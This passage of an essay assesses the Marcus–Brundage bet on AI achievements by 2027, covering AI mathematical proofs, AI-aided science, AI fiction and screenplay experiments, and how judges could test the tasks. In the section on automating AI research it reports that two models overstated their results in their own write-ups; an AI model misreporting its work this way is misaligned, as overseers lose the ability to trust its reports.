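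Mathematicians had also assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they valued the problem mainly because they expected a proof to bring new ideas. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that solving it would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof may contain one of these, but so far it is too long and rough for anyone to tell. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

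Other AI proofs have the same problem. In October an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI's help. But she also noticed that the model had invented a "completely new bizarre code", a mathematical way of encoding information, as her husband, Scott Aaronson, reported on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. An idea that surprises a specialist this much might change the field once people understand it. It might also turn out to be needlessly complicated, and Moshkovitz still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

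A discovery can hardly shift a paradigm while nobody understands it. Hexagon, a website for new mathematics papers, asks contributors how much of a paper a human understands, and Anthropic answered "some parts" for the 3-SAT algorithm. Human understanding may improve quickly, though. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

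That refutation also has the best claim to have changed what experts believe. For 27 years, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard. Szeider notes that every such argument now starts from a false assumption. The problems may still be hard, but researchers need new reasons for thinking so. The proof that VP ≠ VNP confirmed what specialists expected, but its methods may turn out to be more useful. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks they go far beyond earlier techniques, though he says researchers still need to find out how widely the new methods apply. Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

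Some skeptics would object that people posed all these problems. This is a reasonable objection to calling AI an independent scientist, but a weaker one to calling these results discoveries, because many laureates also became famous by answering questions that others had asked. A stronger objection is that a field's famous problems reflect its existing way of thinking, so Kuhn would have described most of these results as very difficult puzzle-solving.

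If mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science, the candidates compare as follows.

| Result | Nobel caliber? | Paradigm-shifting? | Little human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Probably | Arguably, because many arguments relied on it | Yes, for the core algorithm |
| VP ≠ VNP | Probably | Too early to tell | Apparently yes |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | Probably | Too early to tell | Apparently yes |
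| Riemann hypothesis is true | Yes | Too early to tell | No |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Doubtful | No sign of it yet | No |

### Biology, chemistry, physics and medicine

People do much more of the work in the natural sciences, partly because someone has to run the experiments. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks from the bet, so a judge could reasonably let people run experiments that the AI designed. It would then matter whether the idea behind the discovery came from the AI or from a person.

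Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses, is a well-known example from biology. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion was that they use the tails of different viruses to get into new cells. The researchers had already found this in experiments but not yet published it. This was good evidence that AI can produce a sound hypothesis, but people had chosen the question and discovered the answer first. Marcus counted the co-scientist among the best work of its kind, but objected that human scientists still did the choosing.

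AI did more of the thinking in *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, searched for treatments for a common cause of blindness. It suggested experiments, analysed the results and proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work. The evidence came from cells in a dish and was far from showing that the drug helps patients.

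A drug called rentosertib has got further. AI software from the company Insilico Medicine identified a protein to target in a deadly lung disease and designed a molecule to block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the most successful dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only a larger trial can confirm this result. People also directed the project throughout, and a promising drug for one disease doesn't introduce a new way of thinking about medicine.

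*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) shows that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, can occur under special conditions. Physicists had generally assumed it could not. The human authors worked out small cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro spotted a general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it. The authors then checked the proof. The AI made a real theoretical contribution, but physicists had found the problem and done the groundwork.

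None of these findings meets all three conditions, and at least the first two are well below Nobel caliber. Models have improved greatly since these papers appeared, so AI may now be able to propose better ideas. But testing those ideas will still take time, because cells take days to grow and drug trials take years. A medical discovery that AI makes in late 2027 could therefore still be unconfirmed when the judges decide.

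### Research without a clear target

The mathematical problems were stated precisely, and a computer could check the answers. Most scientists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when a result is misleading and know when to stop, and agents have done much worse at these tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the unpublished work's authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and the study appeared in July, before the autumn's mathematical results. It is still relevant because the judges had worked on the questions themselves.

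In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently created but the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to work without supervision. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

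These failures suggest that AI is not yet an all-round scientist, but they don't make the mathematical discoveries less impressive. The bet requires AI to make discoveries of a certain quality, not to be good at every kind of research, and some great mathematicians would make poor biologists. Planned Obsolescence (2026), reviewing its own forecasts in August, said it had chosen its milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. A list of famous conjectures has the same bias. Williams thinks the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

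### Verdict on Task 9

On a strict reading, AI has not done Task 9. Nobody has shown an AI system making a Nobel-caliber discovery about the natural world largely by itself. In mathematics and computer science, a strict judge would also want evidence that AI's ideas had changed how researchers work. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest, but it is less than two months old.

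On a lenient reading, AI has probably done the task if the judges count mathematics and theoretical computer science as science. AI has now settled several major questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, and most people would regard settling such a question as a discovery of the highest rank. Anthropic reports that in at least one case nobody helped the AI find the central argument. If the judges accept only the natural sciences, AI has not done the task on either reading.

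Brundage's case may get stronger even if AI makes no further discoveries. By the time the judges meet in 2028, mathematicians will have had more than a year to study the autumn's proofs. If they have found new ideas in the proofs and used them elsewhere, it will be much easier to defend calling the proofs "paradigm-shifting".

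## Writing prize-level books and screenplays

Tasks 7 and 8 require AI to write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement. Task 7 covers both fiction and non-fiction, so AI would fail it if it could write a novel of that caliber but not a work of history or reporting.

Good critics can disagree about whether a novel is any good, so for these two tasks the judges of the bet will have to rely heavily on other people's taste.

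### What "Pulitzer-caliber" could mean

The Pulitzer Prizes have "no set criteria" for judging, according to their *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the juries and the board decide what makes a work "distinguished". An expert jury names three finalists in each category, and the board generally picks the winner from those. For the screenplay Oscars, screenwriters in the Academy choose the nominees and the wider membership votes on the winner. All of them judge the script through a finished film.

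The bet's wording could therefore mean at least three things.

| Meaning | Possible evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough to win | A jury ranks the work above that year's finalists | Winning also depends on the competition and the jurors' tastes |
| Good enough for a shortlist | A jury puts the work in its top three | The other entries may be weak |
| Good enough for experts to mistake it for prizewinning work | Experts can't tell it apart from such work | A convincing imitation may contain nothing new |

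"Caliber" refers to a work's quality rather than whether it won, so the shortlist is the most natural standard. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no award for fiction, but few people would deny that at least one of the three finalists was Pulitzer-caliber.

One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post preferred the third meaning, in which judges would receive books or screenplays they had never read and try to pick out the ones AI had written. AI would pass if they grouped one of its works with the award-winning human ones. This test partly measures something other than quality, because experts might recognize an excellent AI novel by a single mannerism. AI could also pass with one lucky success.

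The 2026 Pulitzer winners give an idea of the standard a system would have to match in both fiction and nonfiction. Daniel Kraus won the fiction prize for *Angel Down*, a single-sentence novel in which soldiers in the First World War find a fallen angel in No Man's Land. Bold Scholar News' *The 2026 Pulitzer Prize winners* (2026) reported that Brian Goldstone won a prize for a book about working and homeless people in America.

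### Why a real prize is unlikely to settle the matter

The rules largely exclude the most obvious proof, which would be an actual prize. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) state that screenplays "must be human-authored to be eligible". The Academy may also ask filmmakers how they used AI. A film needs a theatrical release to qualify, so nobody can enter an unfilmed script.

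The Next Web reads the rule as letting a human author use AI tools, much as writers use research or conversations with colleagues. If that is right, a script written with AI's help could win an Oscar but would probably involve too much human work for Task 8. The rule bars a script written by AI alone from winning, though such a script would satisfy Task 8.

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* for 2027 does not explicitly ban AI, but it excludes language models by requiring authors to be US citizens, permanent residents or people who have long made the United States their main home. A person could easily enter an AI-written book under their own name, since the organization accepts self-published books in print for a $75 fee.

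Someone who wants to hide AI's role in a Pulitzer entry might soon have to lie about it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2027 Pulitzer Prize Contest Open to Drama Entries* (2026) requires playwrights to state whether they used AI tools and what the tools contributed. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that book entrants will face a disclosure rule from next year. It also quotes the prizes' administrator, Marjorie Miller, saying that AI might not be appropriate for "writing and editing stories".

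Timing is also a problem because each spring's Pulitzers go to books from the previous calendar year. A book that AI wrote in late 2027 and a publisher released in 2028 could not win until spring 2029, probably after the bet's judges had finished.

### Blind comparisons of short passages

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Marilynne Robinson, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

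The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by further training a separate copy of the model on each author's complete works, except the passages that the human writers were imitating.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written. It also uses figures from a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which gives a slightly different result for the trained writers' view of the fine-tuned model.

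| AI system | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | 17% | 50–62%, depending on the model |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58–62% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, probably in part because it removed habits that experts dislike, such as clichés. The novelist Vauhini Vara, a Pulitzer finalist whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, had complained that ChatGPT's voice is polite and predictable, whereas great characters "aren't polite".

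General readers liked AI's writing even without fine-tuning. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages. But these preferences are weak evidence of prize quality, because the general readers in the experiment hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on writing quality was about 0.1, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained writers' agreement was 0.41 for the ordinary models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned one.

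The two groups also gave different reasons for their preferences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentence structures served the meaning. A Pulitzer jury would read more like the trained writers. Some of the trained writers were shaken to learn they had preferred AI writing, and said they could no longer trust themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing.

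This is strong evidence that AI can write a page of excellent prose. It is weaker evidence for Task 7 because the human competitors were talented young writers imitating someone else, not prizewinners writing in their own voices. The instructions also described what happened in a real passage by the acclaimed author, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent the scene.

The fine-tuned model also copied its voice from an existing author. Atwood's readers might enjoy a perfect imitation of her, but a jury looking for distinguished new fiction would have good reason to prefer an unfamiliar voice.

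On the other hand, the experiment used models from 2024, and today's are far more capable. No one seems to have repeated it with the leading models of late 2026. A new version could ask both sides to write in their own styles.

### From passages to whole works

A 100,000-word novel is more than 220 times as long as the passages in that experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because they thought models could not yet keep a long narrative coherent, though they expected this to change.

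Simple inconsistencies are probably the easiest flaws to fix. If a character has a brother in chapter 3 and is an only child in chapter 30, an AI agent can find the contradiction by rereading the draft. It is harder to notice that a book would be better without a competently written chapter.

Structure may be a larger problem. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the prompts. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, ten times the length of Chakrabarty's passages.

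The researchers described each story by 304 features, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator comments on its themes. They then trained a program to tell the human stories from the AI ones. Even without any information about style, it scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Editing the AI stories to improve their style did not make them harder to recognize.

The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single, tidy plot. The human stories moved around more in time, left the main character's choices more morally ambiguous and more often included a surprise that made the reader reinterpret earlier scenes. The AI stories also differed by model. GPT-5.4 often used gossip to advance the plot, for example, while events in Claude's stories barely escalated.

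These differences don't prove that the AI stories were worse. Russell and colleagues did not ask readers which stories they preferred, and a tidy story can be a very good one. Editors had also worked on the human stories, while the bet's suggested budget would let a system plan, discard and rewrite many times. But the AI stories resembled one another more than the human ones did, and a prize jury that reads hundreds of books is likely to notice a familiar structure. It isn't clear that fine-tuning a model on passages of a few hundred words would teach it to structure stories better.

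Researchers usually have AI judge novel-length writing. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) uses two small models as editors. They check the logic of the whole story, whether individual chapters are necessary, and the rhythm and clarity of five random sentences. The researchers then count the editors' comments. In *POLARIS* (2026), GPT-5.4 is both a judge and a competitor.

Such methods can help a developer find flaws but are poorly suited to finding a prizewinner, because a daring book may attract more criticism than a safe one. For example, an editor could not check five sentences of *Angel Down* for variety, since the whole book is a single sentence.

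### Screenplays

Screenplays are easier in some ways. A typical one has about 110 pages with a lot of white space, so it may be only a quarter as long as a novel. It consists mostly of dialogue and brief descriptions of action, which leaves less room for overwritten prose. But the writer can't state what a character is thinking, because the audience has to work it out from what the actors say and do.

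There is less evidence about AI's screenplays than about its fiction. In *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025), more than 20 professional writers of Chinese television drama scored AI-written scripts. They are suitable judges, but the test covered 32 separate scenes from four series, and even excellent scenes would not show that AI can write a whole film.

*CML-Bench* (2025) uses excerpts from 100 classic scripts to measure whether dialogue is coherent, characters are consistent and plots are reasonable. Many forgettable films meet all three standards. No one seems to have published a blind comparison of complete AI screenplays with Oscar-nominated ones.

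Marcus and Brundage also did not specify whether the screenplay must be original. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) lists separate awards for original and adapted screenplays. A strict judge would want an original story. If the judges accepted an adaptation, AI could take its characters and plot from a good novel, and so avoid many of the ways *StoryScope* suggests its writing differs from people's.

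### Non-fiction and new reporting

Under the Pulitzer guidelines, general non-fiction should be "distinguished and appropriately documented". A model has no life of its own to write a memoir about, but it could attempt history, biography or reporting.

AI is already useful for the part of this work that involves documents. The Decoder reports that eight winners and finalists of the journalism prizes disclosed using AI in 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* used a language model to summarize thousands of public documents about floods in Texas, and the Associated Press used one to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology. Journalists led both investigations.

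A history based on digitized records is the most plausible kind of Pulitzer-caliber non-fiction book for an AI to write. An agent could read far more letters, court records and old newspapers than any historian. But many archives exist only on paper, and the agent would still have to find something important to say about what it read.

Interviews are a bigger obstacle. Someone who has lost their home may not want to talk to a machine about it, and an official risking their job may not trust one. A reporter can also visit someone many times and notice what the person avoids discussing.

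The bet's ten person-weeks could help with some of this. A judge might let an assistant photograph papers that the AI had asked for, by analogy with laboratory work in Task 9. But an assistant who interviews people and decides what to ask next is doing part of the author's job. Ten weeks is also very little time for a book that depends on knowing people for years.

Finally, the book must be accurate. AI can probably write a short biography with few serious errors when it has good sources. But a 300-page book contains thousands of claims, and some of its most important sources may be private conversations.

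### Two disputed cases from 2026

AI-written novels are already common, at least among self-published books. Russell and colleagues report that the detector Pangram flagged nearly 20 per cent of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. This shows how easy it has become to produce a novel, but it doesn't measure how good an AI-written novel can be.

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and the publisher Hachette released it in Britain that autumn. After *The New York Times* approached Hachette with evidence that AI had written much of the book, the company cancelled the US edition in March 2026, as Somers (2026) reported in *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*.

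A test by Pangram's founder suggested that 78 per cent of the text was AI-generated. Ballard denies using AI and says an editor was responsible for the disputed passages, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. Nobody outside the project knows who wrote what, so the book can't show what AI can do with little human involvement. Even if the detector was right, the case would show only that a major publisher had accepted a partly AI-written horror novel. The newspaper's own analysis found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives, which suggests the book is not of Pulitzer caliber.

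The second case concerns the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which received 7,806 entries in 2026, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. In May the literary magazine *Granta* published the Caribbean regional winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. The writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi soon pointed to passages he thought were typical of ChatGPT, as Scroll.in reported, and others ran the story through AI detectors.

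The prize's organizers examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes for the regional winners' stories. In its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), the Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that AI had not written any of the stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

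The story is therefore not an example of AI winning a literary prize, but it shows how readily readers now suspect AI, which could distort a blind test. Nazir's drafts helped to show that a person had written his story. For the bet, a developer could similarly keep every instruction, draft and edit to show that people had contributed little to a book.

### How a blind jury could test both tasks

The judges of the bet could organize their own competition. If a system wrote five novels within the bet's cost limit, they could mix them with five human novels shortlisted for a serious prize, remove the names and covers, and give all ten to juries of experienced prize jurors. Each jury would pick its top three, as a Pulitzer jury does. Other juries would do the same with non-fiction and screenplays.

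The human works must be unfamiliar to the jurors. Jurors would recognize recent Pulitzer finalists, but perhaps not books shortlisted in countries whose literature they don't follow. Oscar-nominated scripts are even harder to disguise, because most jurors will have seen the films. The organizers could use scripts from finished but unreleased films, then wait to see which are nominated.

One jury would not be enough, because jurors choosing at random would put any particular AI novel in their top three 30 per cent of the time. The chance of that novel reaching the top three of three separate juries would be 2.7 per cent (0.3³), but with five AI novels in the competition, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about 13 per cent. A fourth jury would reduce this to about 4 per cent.

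More juries mean a lot more reading. Ten novels of 100,000 words would take each juror nearly 70 hours at 250 words a minute. Letting jurors read only the first chapters would save time, but they couldn't judge the overall structure or the ending, and doubts about how well AI handles these are among the main reasons for doubting it.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) shows how hard it is to get clear results from longer texts. In the study, 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgements when they compared the two closely, and in 19 of 30 when they read each version straight through. If readers had no preference, the human versions would still win at least 19 of the 30 by chance about one time in ten.

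Jurors should also have time to reconsider. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) studied 115 readers of AI-generated stories and found that reflection substantially changed both their ratings and how much they agreed with each other.

### Selection and secrecy

The drafts would cost very little to write. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that generating 100,000 words of raw text cost $3, compared with $25,000 for a manuscript of that length by one of their trained writers. At that price, $1 million would pay for more than 300,000 drafts. A stronger model that revised its work would cost far more, but it could still write many novels and submit the best.

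The organizers should check who chooses which draft to submit. If the system ranks its own drafts, the choice is part of its performance. But an editor who reads 50 AI novels and submits the only good one has supplied much of the taste that Task 7 is supposed to test.

The jurors must also agree not to ask a chatbot who wrote the books, because a single question could reveal the answer. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Fable 5.2 could often name the human author too. It identified the writers of all 15 stories by very popular authors, although the stories had appeared after its training data ended.

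Jurors might still suspect that AI wrote a book, and some would mark it down for that. The effect may be smaller than it seems, at least among ordinary readers. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave a short story an average rating of 4.72 when told that a person wrote it, 4.52 when told that AI did, and 4.37 when told nothing. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Prize jurors have more at stake, so the organizers should ask them to guess whether a person or AI wrote each book after they have submitted their rankings. If the AI books did badly only with jurors who had guessed correctly, prejudice might be part of the reason.

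### What a jury could miss

A jury that read only one AI novel might find it original without realizing that the system's next ten novels would have the same structure. Submitting five novels partly solves this. The jury might also admire a voice that the system copied from an author the jurors had never read, so someone should compare the books with the system's training material where possible.

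In non-fiction, an invented interview can be more moving than a real one. The jurors can judge the writing, but fact-checkers would have to listen to recordings, look up documents and contact the people quoted. Without these checks, the competition would reward AI for making things up, a fault Marcus has warned about for years.

A screenplay also has to work on screen. Experienced readers can usually tell whether a scene is playable, but some scripts that seem flat on the page work well with good actors. Filming the AI's script would not show how good the script itself is, because the director and actors would be improving it, and the cost would probably exceed the bet's suggested limit. A reading by professional actors would be a reasonable compromise if the human scripts were read the same way.

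### Verdicts on Tasks 7 and 8

On a strict reading, AI has done neither task. No one seems to have shown that a qualified jury, judging blind, would shortlist a complete AI-written book or screenplay alongside prize-level human work. Task 7 requires this for both a novel and a work of non-fiction.

AI has probably not done Task 7, even on a lenient reading. A 2024 model could already write a page that trained writers preferred to their peers' work, so a current model may well be able to write a novel that some jurors would shortlist. But there is no good evidence that it could do so regularly, and non-fiction is a further obstacle. AI's best chance of doing the task by the end of 2027 is probably to write both a history based on digitized records and a novel that it has revised many times.

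Brundage has a better chance with Task 8 than with Task 7 because a screenplay is shorter and needs no new reporting. His chance is better still if the judges accept an adaptation. On a lenient reading, AI has probably not done Task 8 yet, but this is the least certain of the verdicts because tests with complete scripts are lacking.

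## How many tasks are done, and how the wording decides it

By early December 2026, AI had done none of the ten tasks on a strict reading of their wording and probably eight on a lenient reading, which is the number Brundage needs to win. One of the eight is the scientific discovery, which counts only if the judges treat mathematics and theoretical computer science as science.

### The ten verdicts

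| Task | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Main doubt about the lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | Not done | Probably done | Knowing when to laugh |
| 2. Novels | Not yet demonstrated | Very probably done | Unreliable narrators and changing motives |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | Not yet demonstrated | Very probably done | Lively writing |
| 4. Video games | Not done | Probably done | Games that don't wait for the player |
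| 5. Legal briefs | Not yet demonstrated | Very probably done | Persuasiveness |
| 6. Code | Not done | Probably done | Users who can't read code |
| 7. Books | Not done | Probably not done | Few tests of whole books |
| 8. Screenplays | Not done | Probably not done | No tests of complete scripts |
| 9. Discoveries | Not done | Probably done, if mathematics counts | Whether the results are "paradigm-shifting" |
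| 10. Proofs | Not yet demonstrated | Very probably done | Formal statements that differ from the paper's |

"Not done" means a strict judge has good reason to expect AI to fail. "Not yet demonstrated" means AI may well meet the strict standard, but nobody has published a trial that shows it.

If trials in 2027 confirmed all four undemonstrated tasks, the strict count would be four. Not even human programmers could pass Task 6 on a strict reading, so to win, Brundage would need four of the other five tasks (films, games, books, screenplays and discoveries). He is therefore unlikely to win if the panel is strict, even after another year of rapid progress.

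### Why Brundage needs a prize-level task

Even if AI does Tasks 1 to 6 and Task 10, Brundage still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize caliber. If AI fails one of those seven tasks, he needs two of the three prize-level tasks, and if it fails two, he needs all three. If it fails three, he loses the bet.

At present, Brundage gets from seven tasks to eight only if Task 9 counts. The bet could therefore depend on whether a theorem is a "scientific discovery", which has more to do with how universities divide up subjects than with what AI can do. The judges wouldn't have to settle that question if an AI wrote a good enough screenplay, because that would be the eighth task.

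### Four kinds of vague wording

Tasks 2 and 6 use the word "reliably" without specifying a success rate. Once the judges choose one, they can design a trial. If a system succeeds 29 times in a row, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent threshold, they would need 299 successes in a row, which is feasible to test with questions about novels but very laborious with 10,000-line programs.

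"Almost any new video game" lacks a number too, but it also leaves open which games count. A system might be able to learn every turn-based game but no fast action game. It would pass on 70 per cent of the judges' sample if the other 30 per cent were action games, and on all of it if the judges chose only turn-based puzzle games. A larger sample would not remove this difference, so the judges should decide where the games will come from before they see any results.

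"Bug-free" is clear enough, but no practical test can confirm that code is free of bugs, so the judges will have to use another standard. They have the discretion to do so, but they will be replacing the bet's wording rather than interpreting it.

"Caliber" depends on taste, so people could disagree about the result of even a very large trial. But a vague standard can still settle a bet if the result is clear to the loser.

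This happened in Daniel Litt's bet about AI-written mathematics papers. *2025 in AI predictions* gives the standard as "Annals-quality", a reference to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. That is about as vague as "Pulitzer-caliber". Yet according to Be Giant, Litt had conceded by August 2026, with more than three years left.

Marcus could concede in the same way, but this seems less likely for the books and screenplays, because experienced readers often disagree about novels, while mathematicians agree fairly well on whether a theorem is correct and important.

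### How much a demand for consistency matters

A system that succeeds once may not succeed reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The table shows how the five best models did.

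| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one success in four tries | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right answers across repeated tries and all the variants | 85.8% on average |

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent for consistency. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, all five models would pass if the judges counted single tries but fail if they required consistency.

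The exam probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The models also had no tools, whereas an agent in the bet would. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The results therefore matter more for films and games than for novels, briefs and proofs.

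A demand for perfect consistency would also be unfair to people. Human readers judged about 97 per cent of single claims correctly in the NoCha test of novels. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a person or an AI system has only a 22 per cent chance of answering 50 questions in a row correctly, so most readers would fail too. A sensible judge would require AI to be about as consistent as a competent person.

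### When a single success is enough

One reader of the bet worried about flukes, with good reason. A system that avoids invented cases in only one brief out of ten has an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one clean brief in 20 attempts. The judges would learn almost nothing about the system if a developer showed them only that brief.

But many failed attempts are harmless when a machine can identify the successful one. If an AI system finds a correct proof in only 1 per cent of its attempts, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean can reject the failed ones. The user receives a correct proof, and the failures use only computing time, which the bet's suggested budget covers.

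Extra attempts help much less with briefs and novels, because no program can reliably pick out the most persuasive argument or the best book.

A single success is also better evidence when it is unlikely to be luck. A system might write one obituary without errors by chance, but it could hardly guess its way to settling a question that experts had failed to answer for decades. The judges therefore don't need to ask how often the system succeeds at Task 9. They might still want more than one result, because Marcus and Brundage wrote "discoveries" in the plural.

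### Which systems count

The bet covers systems that "exist" by the end of 2027, whether or not they have been released. An internal model at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore count, even if the public could not use it until 2028. The company would have to agree to give the judges access to the model, or at least good records of what it had done. The judges would also have to exclude any improvements made after 2027.

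The feasibility clause goes further by letting the judges count something that nobody has built. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster made a similar judgement about a prediction outside the bet, that AI would be able to make a good computer game from a one-paragraph prompt. The forecaster suspected that people had given more guidance than that for most of the AI-made games on sale, but thought a good general-purpose harness could probably produce one that met the strict criteria. A judge could call that prediction fulfilled under the feasibility clause, but not under a rule that required an existing game.

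The result could also depend heavily on whether one system must do all eight tasks or the judges let two or three systems do them between them. Suppose three companies each have a system with a 70 per cent chance of passing each task, and all the results are independent.

- If any of the three may supply each success, the chance that they pass a particular set of eight tasks between them is about 80 per cent.
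- If one system must pass all eight by itself, the chance that at least one of the three does so is about 16 per cent.

The real gap is probably smaller, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models tend to fail at the same things. Most of the results behind the lenient verdicts also come from general-purpose models with some extra software, rather than single-task systems. A single leading model could probably do most of the eight tasks, but nobody seems to have tried all eight with the same model.

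### Who would pay for the tests

Marcus and Brundage did not say who would pay for trials, and a complete set at their suggested budget would cost hundreds of times the donations. AI companies could afford it and might like the publicity. But a company that ran its own trial could choose favourable films or games and leave failures unreported, so the judges should at least choose the material.

The judges could also save money by starting with the prize-level tasks. If AI fails all three, Marcus has won and the other seven don't need testing. The judges can assess Task 9 mainly from published work, which costs little apart from experts' time. Several of the other tests are also cheap. The blind juries for books and screenplays would take the most human work, since people have to read everything.

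### What the odds imply

If this were an ordinary bet, Brundage would risk $20,000 to win $2,000. He would break even on average if his chance of winning were $20,000/$22,000, or about 91 per cent. Marcus would profit on average if his chance were above about 9 per cent, so his acceptance is very weak evidence of what he expects.

The next table shows what a 91 per cent chance would require, assuming the result on each task is independent of the others.

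| Chance on each of Tasks 1–6 and 10 | Chance on each of Tasks 7–9 | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 40% |
| 99% | 30% | 63% |
| 90% | 60% | 72% |
| 99% | 60% | 92% |

In the first row, AI has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of doing all seven of the easier tasks and a 66 per cent chance of doing at least one of the three prize-level tasks. Multiplying these gives a 31 per cent chance of both. AI could also miss one or two of the seven and make up for it with more of the prize-level tasks, which adds about 8 percentage points.

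Only the last row exceeds 91 per cent, and there Brundage would gain just $140 or so on average. If he took these odds for the money, he must have thought the seven easier tasks nearly certain and each prize-level task more likely than not. But both men give away their stakes whoever wins, so we can't infer from the odds alone that he was this confident.

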